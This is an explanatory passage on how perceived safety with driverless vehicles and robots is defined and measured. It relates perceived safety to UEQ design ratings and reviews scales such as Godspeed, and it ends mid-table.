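# Perceived safety in encounters with automated vehicles and robots, and its relation to a design's attractiveness, dependability and novelty

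## The machines, the design qualities and the questionnaires

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, or judges themselves to be, with a machine such as a driverless car or a robot. Researchers usually measure it with a short questionnaire. Many also use a second questionnaire to measure how attractive, dependable or novel the machine's design seems, and scores on the two often rise and fall together. It is harder to establish whether that pattern reveals anything about the design's actual safety, which depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

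Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, staged a typical encounter in virtual reality. Through a headset, 25 participants watched a computer model of a driverless passenger pod laid over 360-degree video of a real Sydney street that pedestrians share with occasional vehicles, so the pod could not hit anyone. In one encounter, it approached at 2 metres per second, a little faster than a brisk walk, with a band of cyan light pulsing across its lower front. It slowed, its engine sound faded, and it stopped about 2 metres short of the participant. Participants knew what the light meant because the researchers had emailed them a slide explaining it three days earlier and again the day before, then showed it to them on arrival. Each participant met the pod four times, with different lights, and after each encounter filled in questionnaires about the lights and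 their own feelings.

### External interfaces and the people who rate them

The light band is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a term for the lights, text, sound or projections a vehicle uses to signal to people outside it. Designers want these signals to stand in for a human driver's eye contact and hand gestures. Wang and colleagues chose the pulsing cyan band because an earlier crowdsourced survey had found it the most effective light signal for "I am stopping". They added to it in three of the four encounters. In one, the pod's whole body pulsed blue. In another, the pod projected glowing waves onto the ground, and in the third, the paving tiles lit up as the pod rolled over them.

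Other designs put the message into words or symbols. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) is a virtual-reality study with deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing pedestrians. The simulated car had a round cyan light at the top of the windscreen to show that it was driving itself, a light strip low on the bumper, and a display in the grille for text or a symbol. The researchers also tested spoken messages. Further proposals include crosswalks that the car projects onto the road, messages to a device the pedestrian wears, and alerts from poles or kerbstones.

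An external interface of this kind changes what people outside the vehicle know or believe it will do, but not how it brakes, and people can misjudge what it will do. The pod with the pulsing blue body had the same band and stopped in the same way as the others, but eight of the 25 participants found it assertive. Several of them thought of emergency vehicles and felt that it wanted them out of the way.

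*eHMI for All* (2026) extended the testing of external interfaces beyond pedestrians to cyclists and people driving ordinary cars. Passengers judge the vehicle from inside, where they have little or no control over what it does. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran eight studies with 144 people, most of them rides in automated shuttles and cars in Germany. The vehicles went at up to 50 km/h in real traffic, with the safety operator on board that German law requires. The people who rate robots include workers who share a bench with a mechanical arm and people at home with a machine that moves around the living room. Unlike a passenger, who has chosen to use the machine, a pedestrian may just have been in the street when it passed.

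### User experience and its two kinds of quality

Ratings of a design usually fall under the term "user experience". The international standard ISO 9241-210 defines this as a person's perceptions and responses resulting from the use or "anticipated use" of a product, system or service. The definition therefore includes people who have only imagined a ride in a driverless vehicle. User experience is broader than the older concept of usability, which concerns how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people reach particular goals with a product. *Selecting the Appropriate User Experience Questionnaire and Guidance for Interpretation* (Kollmorgen, Hinderks and Thomaschewski, 2025) illustrates the difference with online banking, where people mostly want to get a task done, and social networks, where looks and novelty matter more.

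In *Applying the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) in Different Evaluation Scenarios*, Schrepp, Hinderks and Thomaschewski (2014) point out that the definition is so broad that it gives little help in measuring user experience. They propose treating user experience as a set of distinct qualities, each simple enough to measure separately.

The usual way of sorting those qualities goes back to the psychologist Marc Hassenzahl, who joined the German company Siemens as a usability engineer in 1998. His *A Personal Journey Through User Experience* describes test sessions in which a user got stuck and needed help, but afterwards called the system "interesting" and even "engaging". Usability problems evidently did not determine what people thought of a product. Hassenzahl and others at Siemens therefore wrote down pairs of opposite words for usability, such as simple and complex, and added pairs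 for qualities that usability left out, such as interesting and boring. They named the first group "ergonomic quality" and the second "hedonic quality", and later changed "ergonomic" to "pragmatic" at a reviewer's suggestion. Their first paper on the two qualities appeared in 2000.

Looking back in *User Experience Is All There Is*, Hassenzahl, Burmester and Koller (2021) describe pragmatic quality as a system's perceived ability to support people in their tasks. Hedonic quality is its perceived ability to serve goals that concern the self, such as being stimulated or impressing others. For the pod in Sydney, pragmatic quality includes whether the lights make it clear that the pod will stop, and hedonic quality includes whether they are fun to look at. Hassenzahl no longer treats the two as parallel, and now sees hedonic goals as the reason people use a thing at all, while pragmatic quality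 only removes obstacles. The questionnaire that researchers now use with vehicles and robots still rests on the earlier, simpler division.

### The User Experience Questionnaire

The questionnaire is the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), which three researchers at the software company SAP developed in German in 2005. *Construction and Evaluation of a User Experience Questionnaire* (Laugwitz, Held and Schrepp, 2008) describes how they built it. Fifteen usability experts brainstormed 229 terms. Seven experts then picked their favourites and vetoed terms they thought unsuitable, which left 80 adjectives, each of which was paired with an opposite. Then 153 people used the 80 pairs to rate products, including a statistics package, the address book on their own mobile phone, web browsers and SAP's customer-management software.

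The researchers set aside 14 pairs, such as good and bad, that express acceptance or rejection without giving a reason. The six that best represented this group became the attractiveness scale. For the other 66 pairs, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer similarly, and found five groups. From each group they kept four pairs that belonged clearly to it and only weakly to the others, and they named each scale after its strongest pairs. The finished questionnaire has 26 pairs on six scales.

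| Scale | Kind of quality | What it asks | Word pairs, negative end first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractiveness | Overall liking | Do people like the product? | annoying / enjoyable; bad / good; unlikable / pleasing; unpleasant / pleasant; unattractive / attractive; unfriendly / friendly |
| Perspicuity | Pragmatic | Is it easy to understand and to learn? | not understandable / understandable; difficult to learn / easy to learn; complicated / easy; confusing / clear |
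| Efficiency | Pragmatic | Can people do their task without wasted effort? | slow / fast; inefficient / efficient; impractical / practical; cluttered / organized |
| Dependability | Pragmatic | Do people feel in control of the interaction? | unpredictable / predictable; obstructive / supportive; not secure / secure; does not meet expectations / meets expectations |
| Stimulation | Hedonic | Is it exciting and motivating to use? | inferior / valuable; boring / exciting; not interesting / interesting; demotivating / motivating |
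| Novelty | Hedonic | Is it inventive and creative? | dull / creative; conventional / inventive; usual / leading edge; conservative / innovative |

The scale names can mislead, since the attractiveness scale measures general liking. Only one of its six pairs, unattractive / attractive, has much to do with looks, and even that one need not. In Hassenzahl's theory, which Laugwitz and colleagues adopted, a person's liking is the average of their impressions of all the qualities that matter in the situation. The data fitted this theory, because the attractiveness pairs correlated with all five of the other groups of pairs.

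The novelty scale measures how inventive a design seems. None of its four word pairs directly measures whether the rater has encountered such a machine before, though "usual / leading edge" comes close. A pedestrian who passes the same pod every morning could still rate it as innovative.

Dependability has the most mixed set of pairs. The UEQ team's website, *User Experience Questionnaire*, sums up the scale as whether the user feels in control and whether the product is "secure and predictable". In the German original, the third pair is *sicher / unsicher*, and *sicher* is the ordinary German word for both "secure" and "safe". Schrepp (2023), in *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook*, explains that people usually take the pair to mean that the interaction is safe and under their control, but that context can change this reading. Users of a social network took it to mean the security of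 their data, and gave it a negative average while rating the other three dependability pairs highly.

On the form, seven circles separate the two words of each pair, and the rater ticks one. Scores run from −3 at the negative word to +3 at the positive word. Half of the pairs start with the positive word, so the analyst reverses those scores before averaging. Suppose a pedestrian rates a design +2 for predictable, +1 for supportive, +2 for secure and 0 for meeting expectations. Their dependability score is the average of the four, 1.25. The design's score is the average over all raters. In the handbook, Schrepp treats averages between −0.8 and 0.8 as neutral, and notes that averages above +2 or below −2 are very unlikely because people differ and tend to avoid the extreme circles.

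The handbook also has a benchmark of 468 product evaluations, in which an average of 1.25 for dependability would rank as "above average". That label means little for a driverless pod. When Schrepp and colleagues described an earlier version of the benchmark in 2014, 98 of its 163 evaluations were of complex business applications. The questionnaire's wording also comes from business software. It is easy to ask whether software is "efficient" when someone has just used it for a job, but stranger to ask that about a vehicle that has just stopped in front of them.

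The UEQ is a fairly well-constructed questionnaire. It meets 11 of the 13 points on the checklist that the HRI Scale Database, in its entry *User Experience Questionnaire*, applies to scales used in human-robot interaction. It misses one point because the original sample had only 153 people for 80 pairs, or about two people per item, while the checklist specifies ten. It misses the other because the 2008 paper does not list all 80 pairs.

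### Correlation, confidence intervals and reliability

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and near 0 they show no straight-line trend. Laugwitz and colleagues used correlations to check their new scales. They had 13 experienced SAP users do a sales representative's tasks, which took between 33 and 65 minutes, and then fill in the UEQ. Ratings of efficiency correlated with the time taken at −0.73, so people who needed longer tended to give lower ratings. Ratings of novelty correlated with time at 0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few people.

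A rank correlation (Spearman's is the common one) replaces each score with its place in the order before comparing. This suits ratings, because the step from 1 to 2 on a questionnaire may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Say four pedestrians score −1, 0, 1 and 2 for perceived safety and, in the same order, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 for attractiveness. The ordinary coefficient is 0.93, since the last 3 is off the line. The rank correlation is exactly 1, because whoever felt safer also liked the design more. If the middle two people swap their attractiveness scores, it falls to 0.8. When there are no ties, the formula is

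ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of people and d is the difference between one person's two ranks. Here two people are each one rank out, which gives 1 − 12/60.

Wang and colleagues calculated rank correlations separately for each of their four light designs. For the plain cyan band, perceived safety correlated at 0.77 with dependability and at −0.02 with novelty.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a result might be off because of which people happened to take part. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For example, if 25 raters give an average score of 1.2 with a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) of 1, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, so the true average could be almost neutral or clearly positive. Correlations based on 25 people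 also have wide intervals. By a standard approximation, the 0.77 for dependability could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the −0.02 for novelty anything from −0.4 to 0.4. The correlation for dependability is therefore clearly positive but of uncertain size, and the one for novelty could be moderate in either direction. Samples of this size are normal in the field. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis of 487 studies that used the UEQ or one of two similar questionnaires, in which the median number of participants was 20.

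Reliability, in the sense that matters here, is how consistently people answer the items of one scale. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which Schrepp's handbook gives as

α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r),

with n now the number of items and r the average correlation between them. Four items that correlate at 0.5 on average have an alpha of 2/2.5, or 0.8. Six such items reach 0.86, so a longer scale scores higher even when its items agree no better. Common rules of thumb ask for at least 0.6 or 0.7. A high alpha does not show that a scale measures what its name promises, because people can answer four questions very consistently and all four can be about something else.

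Dependability had the lowest alpha of the six scales in both samples for which Laugwitz and colleagues published figures (0.65 and 0.69), and they suggested further work on this relative weakness. In Sydney its alpha was 0.80. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since Schrepp warns that alpha is unstable in samples of 20 to 40 people, and the two early samples had only 13 and 21.

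## What perceived safety means and what it is not

Perceived safety has no fixed definition, unlike the UEQ's six scales, which Laugwitz and colleagues defined when they built the questionnaire. Researchers have defined it as a feeling, as a belief about harm, and as a mixture that includes comfort or trust. The definition they choose affects any correlation they report. If it includes comfort, for example, ratings of perceived safety and comfort will tend to rise and fall together whatever the machine does.

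### A feeling, a belief or a mixture

In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) defined perceived safety as the level of danger a user perceives when interacting with a robot, together with the user's level of comfort. This definition combines a judgement about the robot with a state of the person. They recognised that researchers could ask about either, but assumed that someone who thinks a robot is dangerous will be tense. Their questionnaire, the Godspeed safety scale, measures only the person's state, using three word pairs (anxious / relaxed, agitated / calm and quiescent / surprised). But people can be tense for other reasons. A passenger on a fairground ride may be agitated and surprised while quite sure they will not be harmed.

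Other researchers did not include danger in their definition. In a 2017 survey of methods for safe human-robot interaction, Lasota and colleagues described "psychological safety" as interaction that is comfortable and free of stress (cited in Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021, *Do you feel safe with your robot?*). On that account, a robot can reduce psychological safety through its gaze, speech or social conduct as well as its movements. A rude robot would do so even if it could not physically reach anyone.

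In their 2012 model of why people accept new technology in vehicles, Osswald and colleagues treated perceived safety as a belief about how the technology will affect the user's well-being. Later papers word the definition differently. *Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions* (Figalova, He and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the belief that using automated vehicles will not harm one's well-being. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) quotes it as the belief that using them "will affect his or her well-being", which could be for better or worse. The mention of automated vehicles is probably a later addition, since Dautzenberg and Voß (2022) describe the model as one for vehicle information systems. They also list anxiety as a separate factor in the model, which makes sense if perceived safety is a belief,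 because a person can believe that flying is safe and still feel anxious on a plane.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, define perceived safety as "a climate in which drivers and passengers can feel relaxed ...". This definition includes comfort and repeats the word "safe", so it explains little. In their field experiment, they treated perceived safety more specifically, as something people felt while riding in a particular test vehicle, and trust as an attitude to self-driving vehicles in general. Mösinger's 2017 definition includes trust, describing the sense of security people have when they hand their welfare to a machine whose workings they cannot see.

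Akalin and colleagues give the broadest definition, drawing on work from fields including tourism and clinical psychology. In their view, a person perceives a robot as safe when it causes no distrust, discomfort or lack of control, and when the person is familiar with the robot and the situations it creates and feels confident about what it does and why. Taken literally, this means nobody can fully perceive a robot as safe the first time they encounter it.

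### Perceived safety and actual safety

None of these definitions depends on how likely the machine actually is to hurt someone, whereas engineers start from that likelihood. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A vehicle has functional safety when malfunctions of its electrical and electronic systems create no unreasonable risk.

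Figalova and colleagues take this to imply zero accidents from system failures in automated vehicles, although the wording allows any risk that society accepts. Functional safety is also narrower than actual safety, because a car can endanger people without malfunctioning. For example, it may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even though all its sensors work as designed.

The engineering definition therefore also includes a judgement, made by society. *Factors Influencing the Perception of Safety in Automated Vehicles Interiors* (Fischer, Holder and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes objective traffic safety, which accident and injury statistics can establish, from subjective traffic safety, an individual's mental comparison between the risk they perceive and the risk they are willing to accept. On this view, subjective and objective safety can differ for two reasons. A pedestrian may overestimate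 the chance that a driverless pod will hit them, or may estimate it correctly but accept less risk than society does. Better information about the pod would help only with the overestimate.

The table crosses actual safety with perceived safety and gives an awkward case for each combination.

| | The person feels safe | The person feels unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The situation is safe | A visitor to a laboratory is relaxed around a robot because an experimenter is next door and can step in. | A robot arm swings a tool at high speed near a worker. It cannot reach the worker, who is frightened anyway. |
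| The situation is unsafe | After months without trouble, a driver stops watching the road in a partly automated car that still needs supervision. | A home robot heads straight for someone. They are uneasy, but they are also uneasy when it merely blocks their way. |

People who meet a robot in a laboratory are right to feel safe, because an experimenter can step in. In a study by Akalin and colleagues, several people who played a quiz with a robot said they felt comfortable knowing that the experimenter could come if anything went wrong. This probably influenced their ratings of the robot. The researchers expect people to feel differently where nobody can intervene.

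Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, tested a milder version of the worker's situation. They had 21 people stand 4 metres from the starting point of a four-legged robot, which carried a screwdriver towards them and dropped it about a metre away. The robot could travel at most 3 metres and avoided obstacles by itself, and the researchers kept an emergency stop ready. They told the participants about these precautions. Participants still rated the robot as more dangerous when it walked at 2 metres per second (an average of 2.37 on a six-point scale) than at 0.5 (2.09). Both ratings are low, so probably few people were frightened. The difference was not necessarily irrational, since a faster robot would do more damage if the precautions failed.

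The inattentive driver's situation is unsafe partly because the driver feels safe. Nordhoff and colleagues cite research in which people came to over-trust automation that behaved reliably, and turned to other activities even when told to monitor it. In their own online survey of drivers of partly automated cars, 1% of respondents reported sleeping while the automation was on. Molan and colleagues give an example without automation, in which crash rates rise among new drivers who have had skid training, possibly because the training makes them feel safer and take more risks.

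Bartneck and colleagues describe an early study in which Koay and others gave people a slider to show how comfortable they were with a robot in a mock living room. People signalled discomfort when the robot was on a collision course with them, but also when it blocked their path or moved behind them. From the slider alone, an observer could not have told whether people felt unsafe or were merely annoyed. The evidence is thin because the researchers considered the data from only 7 of the 28 participants reliable.

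### Whether danger is the opposite of safety

Molan and colleagues define perceived danger as the anticipation of harm from a real or imagined interaction, and argue that it is not simply the reverse of perceived safety. People seldom notice that they feel safe until something makes them feel unsafe, whereas a sense of danger is hard to ignore. Someone can therefore sense no danger without actively feeling safe. This might be true of a commuter reading messages as a delivery robot rolls past. If asked to rate themselves between "anxious" and "relaxed", the commuter would still choose an answer, and a researcher would mistake it for a feeling about the robot.

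The argument is plausible, but their own results mostly count against it. They had one group of 104 people and another of 124 rate three videos of robots on both the Godspeed safety scale and a new 12-item questionnaire about danger. The two scores correlated at −0.70 in the first group and −0.69 in the second. Since neither questionnaire is perfectly reliable, these figures understate the link. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the first group the alphas were 0.98 and 0.82, which gives

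−0.70 / √(0.98 × 0.82) ≈ −0.78.

The result for the second group is about −0.83. It is this strong partly because the researchers picked the three videos that covered the widest range of danger.

The second group also ranked the robots from least to most safe. If safety were a feeling distinct from danger, a safety questionnaire should predict that ranking better than a danger questionnaire, but the danger questionnaire predicted it better. This may only mean that three questions about calm and surprise measure safety poorly, but it does not support the idea that safety and danger are separate feelings.

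A better reason to keep them apart is that researchers disagree about whether alertness is a sign of danger or of safety. On the danger questionnaire, people rate how alert, vigilant and cautious they would be, and higher ratings count as more danger. Matsas and Vosniakos, who built a virtual-reality system for training people to work with industrial robots, instead defined "mental safety" in 2017 as greater vigilance and awareness of the robot's motion, without fear, shock or surprise. A worker who watches a robot arm and feels fine would score some danger on the questionnaire, yet would be mentally safe by the 2017 definition.

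Perceived safety and perceived danger are probably close to opposites when people compare robots that range from harmless to alarming. They may not be opposites for someone who is alert but calm, or who is not thinking about the robot at all. To test this, researchers would have to ask people separately about safety and danger in everyday, low-risk encounters. Molan and colleagues used only the danger questionnaire in their low-risk experiment with the walking robot.

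### Comfort, trust and sense of control

In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use comfort, feeling safe and similar terms inconsistently and interchangeably. They describe comfort as a state of ease and pleasantness. In their study, 27 people over 60 rode around Delft for about 20 minutes in a van that seemed to drive itself but had a driver hidden behind a screen. Interviews afterwards showed that passengers could be mentally at ease but physically uncomfortable. A hard seat or a cold cabin makes a ride less comfortable without making anyone feel unsafe.

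Perceived safety and comfort are distinct, but researchers disagree about how they are connected. Peng and colleagues treat perceived safety as one source of comfort. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) calls it an aspect of comfort, though its framework lists it separately from trust, physical safety and "spatial comfort", which concerns distance from the machine. Akalin and colleagues instead treat comfort as an influence on perceived safety.

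Trust involves relying on something. Nordhoff and colleagues quote a widely cited definition of it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you. A visitor behind a factory fence can feel safe from a robot without trusting it to do anything. The difference is harder to see in a car, because getting there unharmed is one of the main things a passenger relies on the car for. One item in the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues asked drivers whether they would "entrust the safety of a close relative" to their car, which concerns both trust and perceived safety. Fischer and colleagues found a large overlap between the factors that earlier studies had linked to trust in automation and those linked to subjective traffic safety.

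Nordhoff and colleagues assumed that feeling safe leads to trust, and estimated the strength of that path at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other researchers they cite assumed that trust leads to feeling safe. Surveying people only once cannot show which assumption is right, because the same strong association would appear either way.

Sense of control is the feeling that one's own actions decide what happens. Airline passengers mostly feel safe even though they have almost no control over the flight, and a learner driver may feel unsafe despite having control of the car.

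### A quiz game with a robot

Akalin and colleagues tried to disturb these feelings one at a time. They had 27 people aged 20 to 37 play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Eighteen of the participants had never seen a real robot. Each participant sat alone with Pepper while the experimenter watched through one-way glass and secretly did its speech recognition. Pepper asked the questions aloud and showed four possible answers on a tablet on its chest. After each round of four questions, participants used the same tablet to rate their perceived safety, comfort, sense of control and trust.

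The first round was an ordinary quiz. In each of the other four the robot misbehaved in a different way:

- To reduce comfort, it made dismissive remarks after every answer, right or wrong, such as "This was an easy one".
- To reduce perceived safety directly, it behaved unpredictably. It announced that it could not move and went to sleep for 30 seconds. Then it woke, came towards the participant with an alarming sound, stopped about 60 centimetres away, and opened and closed its hands twice. It asked the next question as if nothing had happened.
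- To reduce the sense of control, it came equally close, set arithmetic problems and pressed for the answer every 1.5 seconds.
- To reduce trust, it failed at its job. It stopped responding for 30 seconds at a time and marked correct answers wrong.

Half the participants met the unpredictable and failing robot early and the other half met it late. The order made no significant difference to these ratings. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number always means more of the quality.

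| Round | Perceived safety (1 to 5) | Comfort (1 to 7) | Sense of control (1 to 8) | Trust (0 to 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary quiz | 3.70 | 5.02 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Dismissive remarks | 3.34 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 3.54 | 4.55 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Pressing for answers | 2.97 | 3.56 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Failures | 2.90 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

The researchers intended the unpredictable behaviour to lower perceived safety, but ratings were only 0.16 lower than in the ordinary quiz, and the difference was not statistically significant. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerate odd behaviour if it is brief and does not interfere with the task. With 27 participants, the study could also have missed a small real effect.

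Perceived safety fell by 0.80 when the robot failed to understand people and marked their correct answers wrong, five times as far as when it came at someone with an alarming sound. This is strange if the ratings reflect expected injury, because the robot with the alarming sound is surely more threatening. The questionnaire's wording may explain the result. Participants rated how they felt on four word pairs: insecure / secure, anxious / relaxed, uncomfortable / comfortable, and lacking control / in control. They rated the robot on another four: threatening / safe, unfamiliar / familiar, unreliable / reliable, and scary / calming. A participant who rates the robot as unreliable because it marks correct answers wrong therefore lowers its score for perceived safety.

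In interviews afterwards, most participants said they had not known whether the problem was a fault in the robot or their own English pronunciation. Some had pressed the button on the wristband that recorded their pulse, hoping it would control the robot, and one pressed it seven times. The researchers concluded from such comments that transparency, meaning that people can tell what a robot is doing and why, also affects perceived safety.

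A later taxonomy lists six main influences on perceived safety with robots: context of use, comfort, experience and familiarity, predictability and transparency, sense of control, and trust. It connects each to things a designer can change. For sense of control, these include how close the robot comes, from which direction, and how autonomous it is. Context of use is included because the same robot may seem safer in one job than in another. People who watched videos of a robot for elder care commented that they would feel safer with it finding an object at home than reminding them about important medication. The taxonomy organises findings but does not establish which features of a robot cause which feelings.

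### Causes of perceived safety or other names for it

Akalin and colleagues also calculated correlations within each person, to see whether someone who felt safer in one round than in another also felt, for example, more comfortable in it. This accounts for some people giving higher ratings throughout. The correlations from the Sydney pod study instead compared different people's ratings of the same design. In the quiz study, perceived safety correlated at 0.78 with comfort (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84), 0.72 with sense of control (0.60 to 0.79) and 0.67 with trust (0.54 to 0.76). The researchers concluded that these are the main factors that influence perceived safety.

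Part of each correlation must come from item overlap, where two questionnaires contain nearly the same question. The comfort questionnaire also includes a question about whether people felt uncomfortable, and the trust questionnaire also includes one about whether the robot is reliable. One of the three questions about control is about how much stress the participant felt.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much this overlap could matter. Suppose the eight pairs in the safety questionnaire were equally variable and unrelated to one another, and the comfort score repeated one of them. Comfort and perceived safety would then correlate at √(1/8), or about 0.35. If the comfort score were the average of three pairs, the correlation would be √(3/8), or about 0.61. Overlap could therefore account for much of the correlation of 0.78, but one shared pair could not produce it alone.

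The robot's behaviour may also explain the correlations. When the robot pressed people for answers, it took away their sense of control, but it also made them uncomfortable and came within arm's reach. The experiment cannot show whether people felt less safe because they had lost control or whether the robot's behaviour lowered their ratings of safety and control separately. A better test would keep the behaviour the same and give half the participants a stop button.

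Judging by the averages, participants did distinguish control from trust. Control was lowest when the robot pressed for answers and trust was lowest when it failed, while perceived safety was about equally low in both rounds. Comfort was much harder to separate from perceived safety, as their averages correlate at 0.98 across the five rounds. That is only five pairs of numbers, but with these questionnaires comfort looks more like another name for perceived safety than a cause of it.

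Trust and a sense of control are more plausible causes of perceived safety. But Akalin and colleagues had already defined perceived safety as including the absence of distrust and of a lack of control, so some correlation with both was bound to appear. Testing whether control or trust makes people feel safe requires a measure that covers only how safe people feel, with separate questionnaires for control and trust.

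## How perceived safety is measured

Few measures cover only how safe people feel. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) surveys 114 papers on machines ranging from factory arms to drones and self-driving cars. It sorts the measures into four groups: questionnaires, devices that people operate during the encounter, observations of what people do, and signals from the body. Many of the studies used only a questionnaire, probably because questionnaires are cheap.

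### The Godspeed safety scale

The best-known questionnaire is the Godspeed safety scale of 2009. It is one of a series of five short questionnaires about robots, which researchers have translated into 19 languages (Bartneck, 2023, *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*). Weiss and Bartneck found 69 studies that had used the series (2015, *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*). Of these, 37 used the safety scale, slightly fewer than used each of the other four scales.

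The scale grew out of experiments in which Kulić and Croft had people watch an industrial robot arm and rate their own anxiety, calmness and surprise from 1 to 5. Bartneck and colleagues turned these ratings into three word pairs and tried them on 16 people, who each watched the arm make 12 movements at various speeds. The faster it moved, the less relaxed and calm people felt (correlations with speed of −0.53 and −0.55) and the more surprised they were (0.70). The scale therefore responds to speed, which plausibly makes a robot frightening. The other evidence for its validity is indirect. The older ratings had correlated with bodily signals and the new word pairs gave similar results to the older ratings, so Bartneck and colleagues assumed that the new scale was valid too.

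The words in the third pair, quiescent / surprised, are not opposites, and "quiescent", meaning still or inactive, is rare. This pair also puts the untroubled answer first, while the other two put it last. Someone entirely at ease would therefore score 5 for relaxed, 5 for calm and 1 on the third pair. If an analyst forgets to reverse the third score, this person's average is 3.67 instead of 5, and a thoroughly alarmed person's is 2.33 instead of 1.

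The correlations from the 16 people show what this mistake does to reliability. Relaxed and calm correlated at 0.84 with each other, but at −0.71 and −0.73 with surprised. Without the reversal the average correlation is −0.20, and the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives about −1.0, a sign that something is wrong with the scoring. With the reversal the average is 0.762, and

α = 3 × 0.762 / (1 + 2 × 0.762) ≈ 0.91.

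In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the safety scale at first had an alpha of −0.27. Reversing the third pair raised it to 0.72, and the researchers cite earlier papers with the same problem. After looking at the three pairs again, they decided that the pairs fitted perceived safety poorly and left the scale out of their analysis.

Even when scored correctly, the scale is not always consistent. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving using Linear or Slow* (2020), 38 people rated a robot doing a cleaning task, and safety was the only one of the five Godspeed scales with an alpha below 0.7, at 0.63. This is partly because the scale has only three pairs. With five pairs that correlated equally well, its alpha would have been 0.74. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), which used the same three contrasts for a chatbot, also attributes low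 reliability to their mixed content. Its participants gave low ratings for feeling relaxed rather than anxious, but middling ones for calm and for lack of surprise.

The HRI Scale Database's entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the whole series 23% on the checklist that the UEQ nearly passed in full, although it ticks four of the 13 points, which would be 31%. It criticizes the original paper for lacking a factor analysis and a test of validity, among other things. The criticism about validity is a little harsh on the safety scale, given the link with the robot's speed.

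A factor analysis of the safety scale alone would not reveal much, because a single factor can exactly reproduce almost any consistent set of correlations among three item pairs. Adding items from other scales would be more useful, as it could show whether the safety pairs group together and stay separate from likeability, for example. Carpinella and colleagues took a similarly broad approach in 2017, when they drew on the Godspeed questionnaires to build an 18-item scale of robots' social attributes. Their factor analyses produced warmth, competence and discomfort, but no separate factor for safety. The discomfort items, as Rubagotti and colleagues list them, are aggressive, awful, scary, awkward, dangerous and strange. A robot that seems awkward and strange but not dangerous would therefore still score higher on discomfort.

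Ho and MacDorman also worried that the Godspeed questionnaires partly measure how warm a robot seems, whatever quality each scale is named after. Weiss and Bartneck replied that this critique rests on video clips of robots and animated characters, whereas the questionnaires are meant for actual robots. That limits the evidence but gives no reason to think ratings of actual robots are free of the problem.

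All three word pairs in the Godspeed safety scale describe the rater's mood, and none measures how likely the rater thinks the robot is to hurt them, or how badly. Kulić and Croft also had participants rate how much attention they were paying to the robot, to check that it was causing the feelings, but the Godspeed scale has no such check.

Researchers who study automated vehicles have adapted the scale into a four-item version. It keeps anxious / relaxed and agitated / calm, adds unsafe / safe and timid / confident, and drops the third pair, which removes the scoring problem. But three of the four pairs still describe mood or temperament, and raters have to decide whether "unsafe" refers to their feelings or to the vehicle. For example, a pedestrian who is always nervous in traffic but fairly sure that a driverless pod will stop might, on a scale from −3 to +3, choose +2 for safe and −1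 for each of the other three pairs. Their average would be −0.25, slightly on the unsafe side of neutral, even though they expect no harm.

### Questionnaires that mention harm

In 2012 Kamide and colleagues published a 33-item questionnaire for humanoid robots only. One item is that the robot "does not seem to do injury to a human's body". Harmlessness is only one of the questionnaire's six topics, along with performance, acceptance, humanness, toughness and agency. HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* (2024) notes that the developers reported no test of validity.

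In 2021, Cao and colleagues published a scale for the perceived safety of "intelligent connected vehicles", which exchange data with other vehicles or the road network. Molan and colleagues, who drew on the scale for their own questions, group it with measures of feelings such as anxiety and worry, but also with work that treats confidence and control as part of perceived safety. Akalin and colleagues cite it for the importance of control, familiarity and predictability. It therefore seems broader than the Godspeed scale. If it includes control, its scores would correlate with a sense of control by construction, which is also a drawback of the questionnaire in the quiz study.

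The 2025 perceived danger scale is the most thoroughly developed of these questionnaires. Molan and colleagues started with 22 questions taken from earlier scales or written to fit their definition of perceived danger. In their first experiment, 340 people each watched one of four videos. In one, a large robot arm turned a person in a chair upside down and launched them out of it. In another, a robot touched a young girl's cheeks. Viewers answered the questions as if they were the person in the video, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

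A factor analysis sorted the questions into four groups. To shorten the scale, the researchers kept only the three questions that belonged most clearly to each group.

| Sub-dimension | Questions at the start | What the three remaining questions are about |
| --- | --- | --- |
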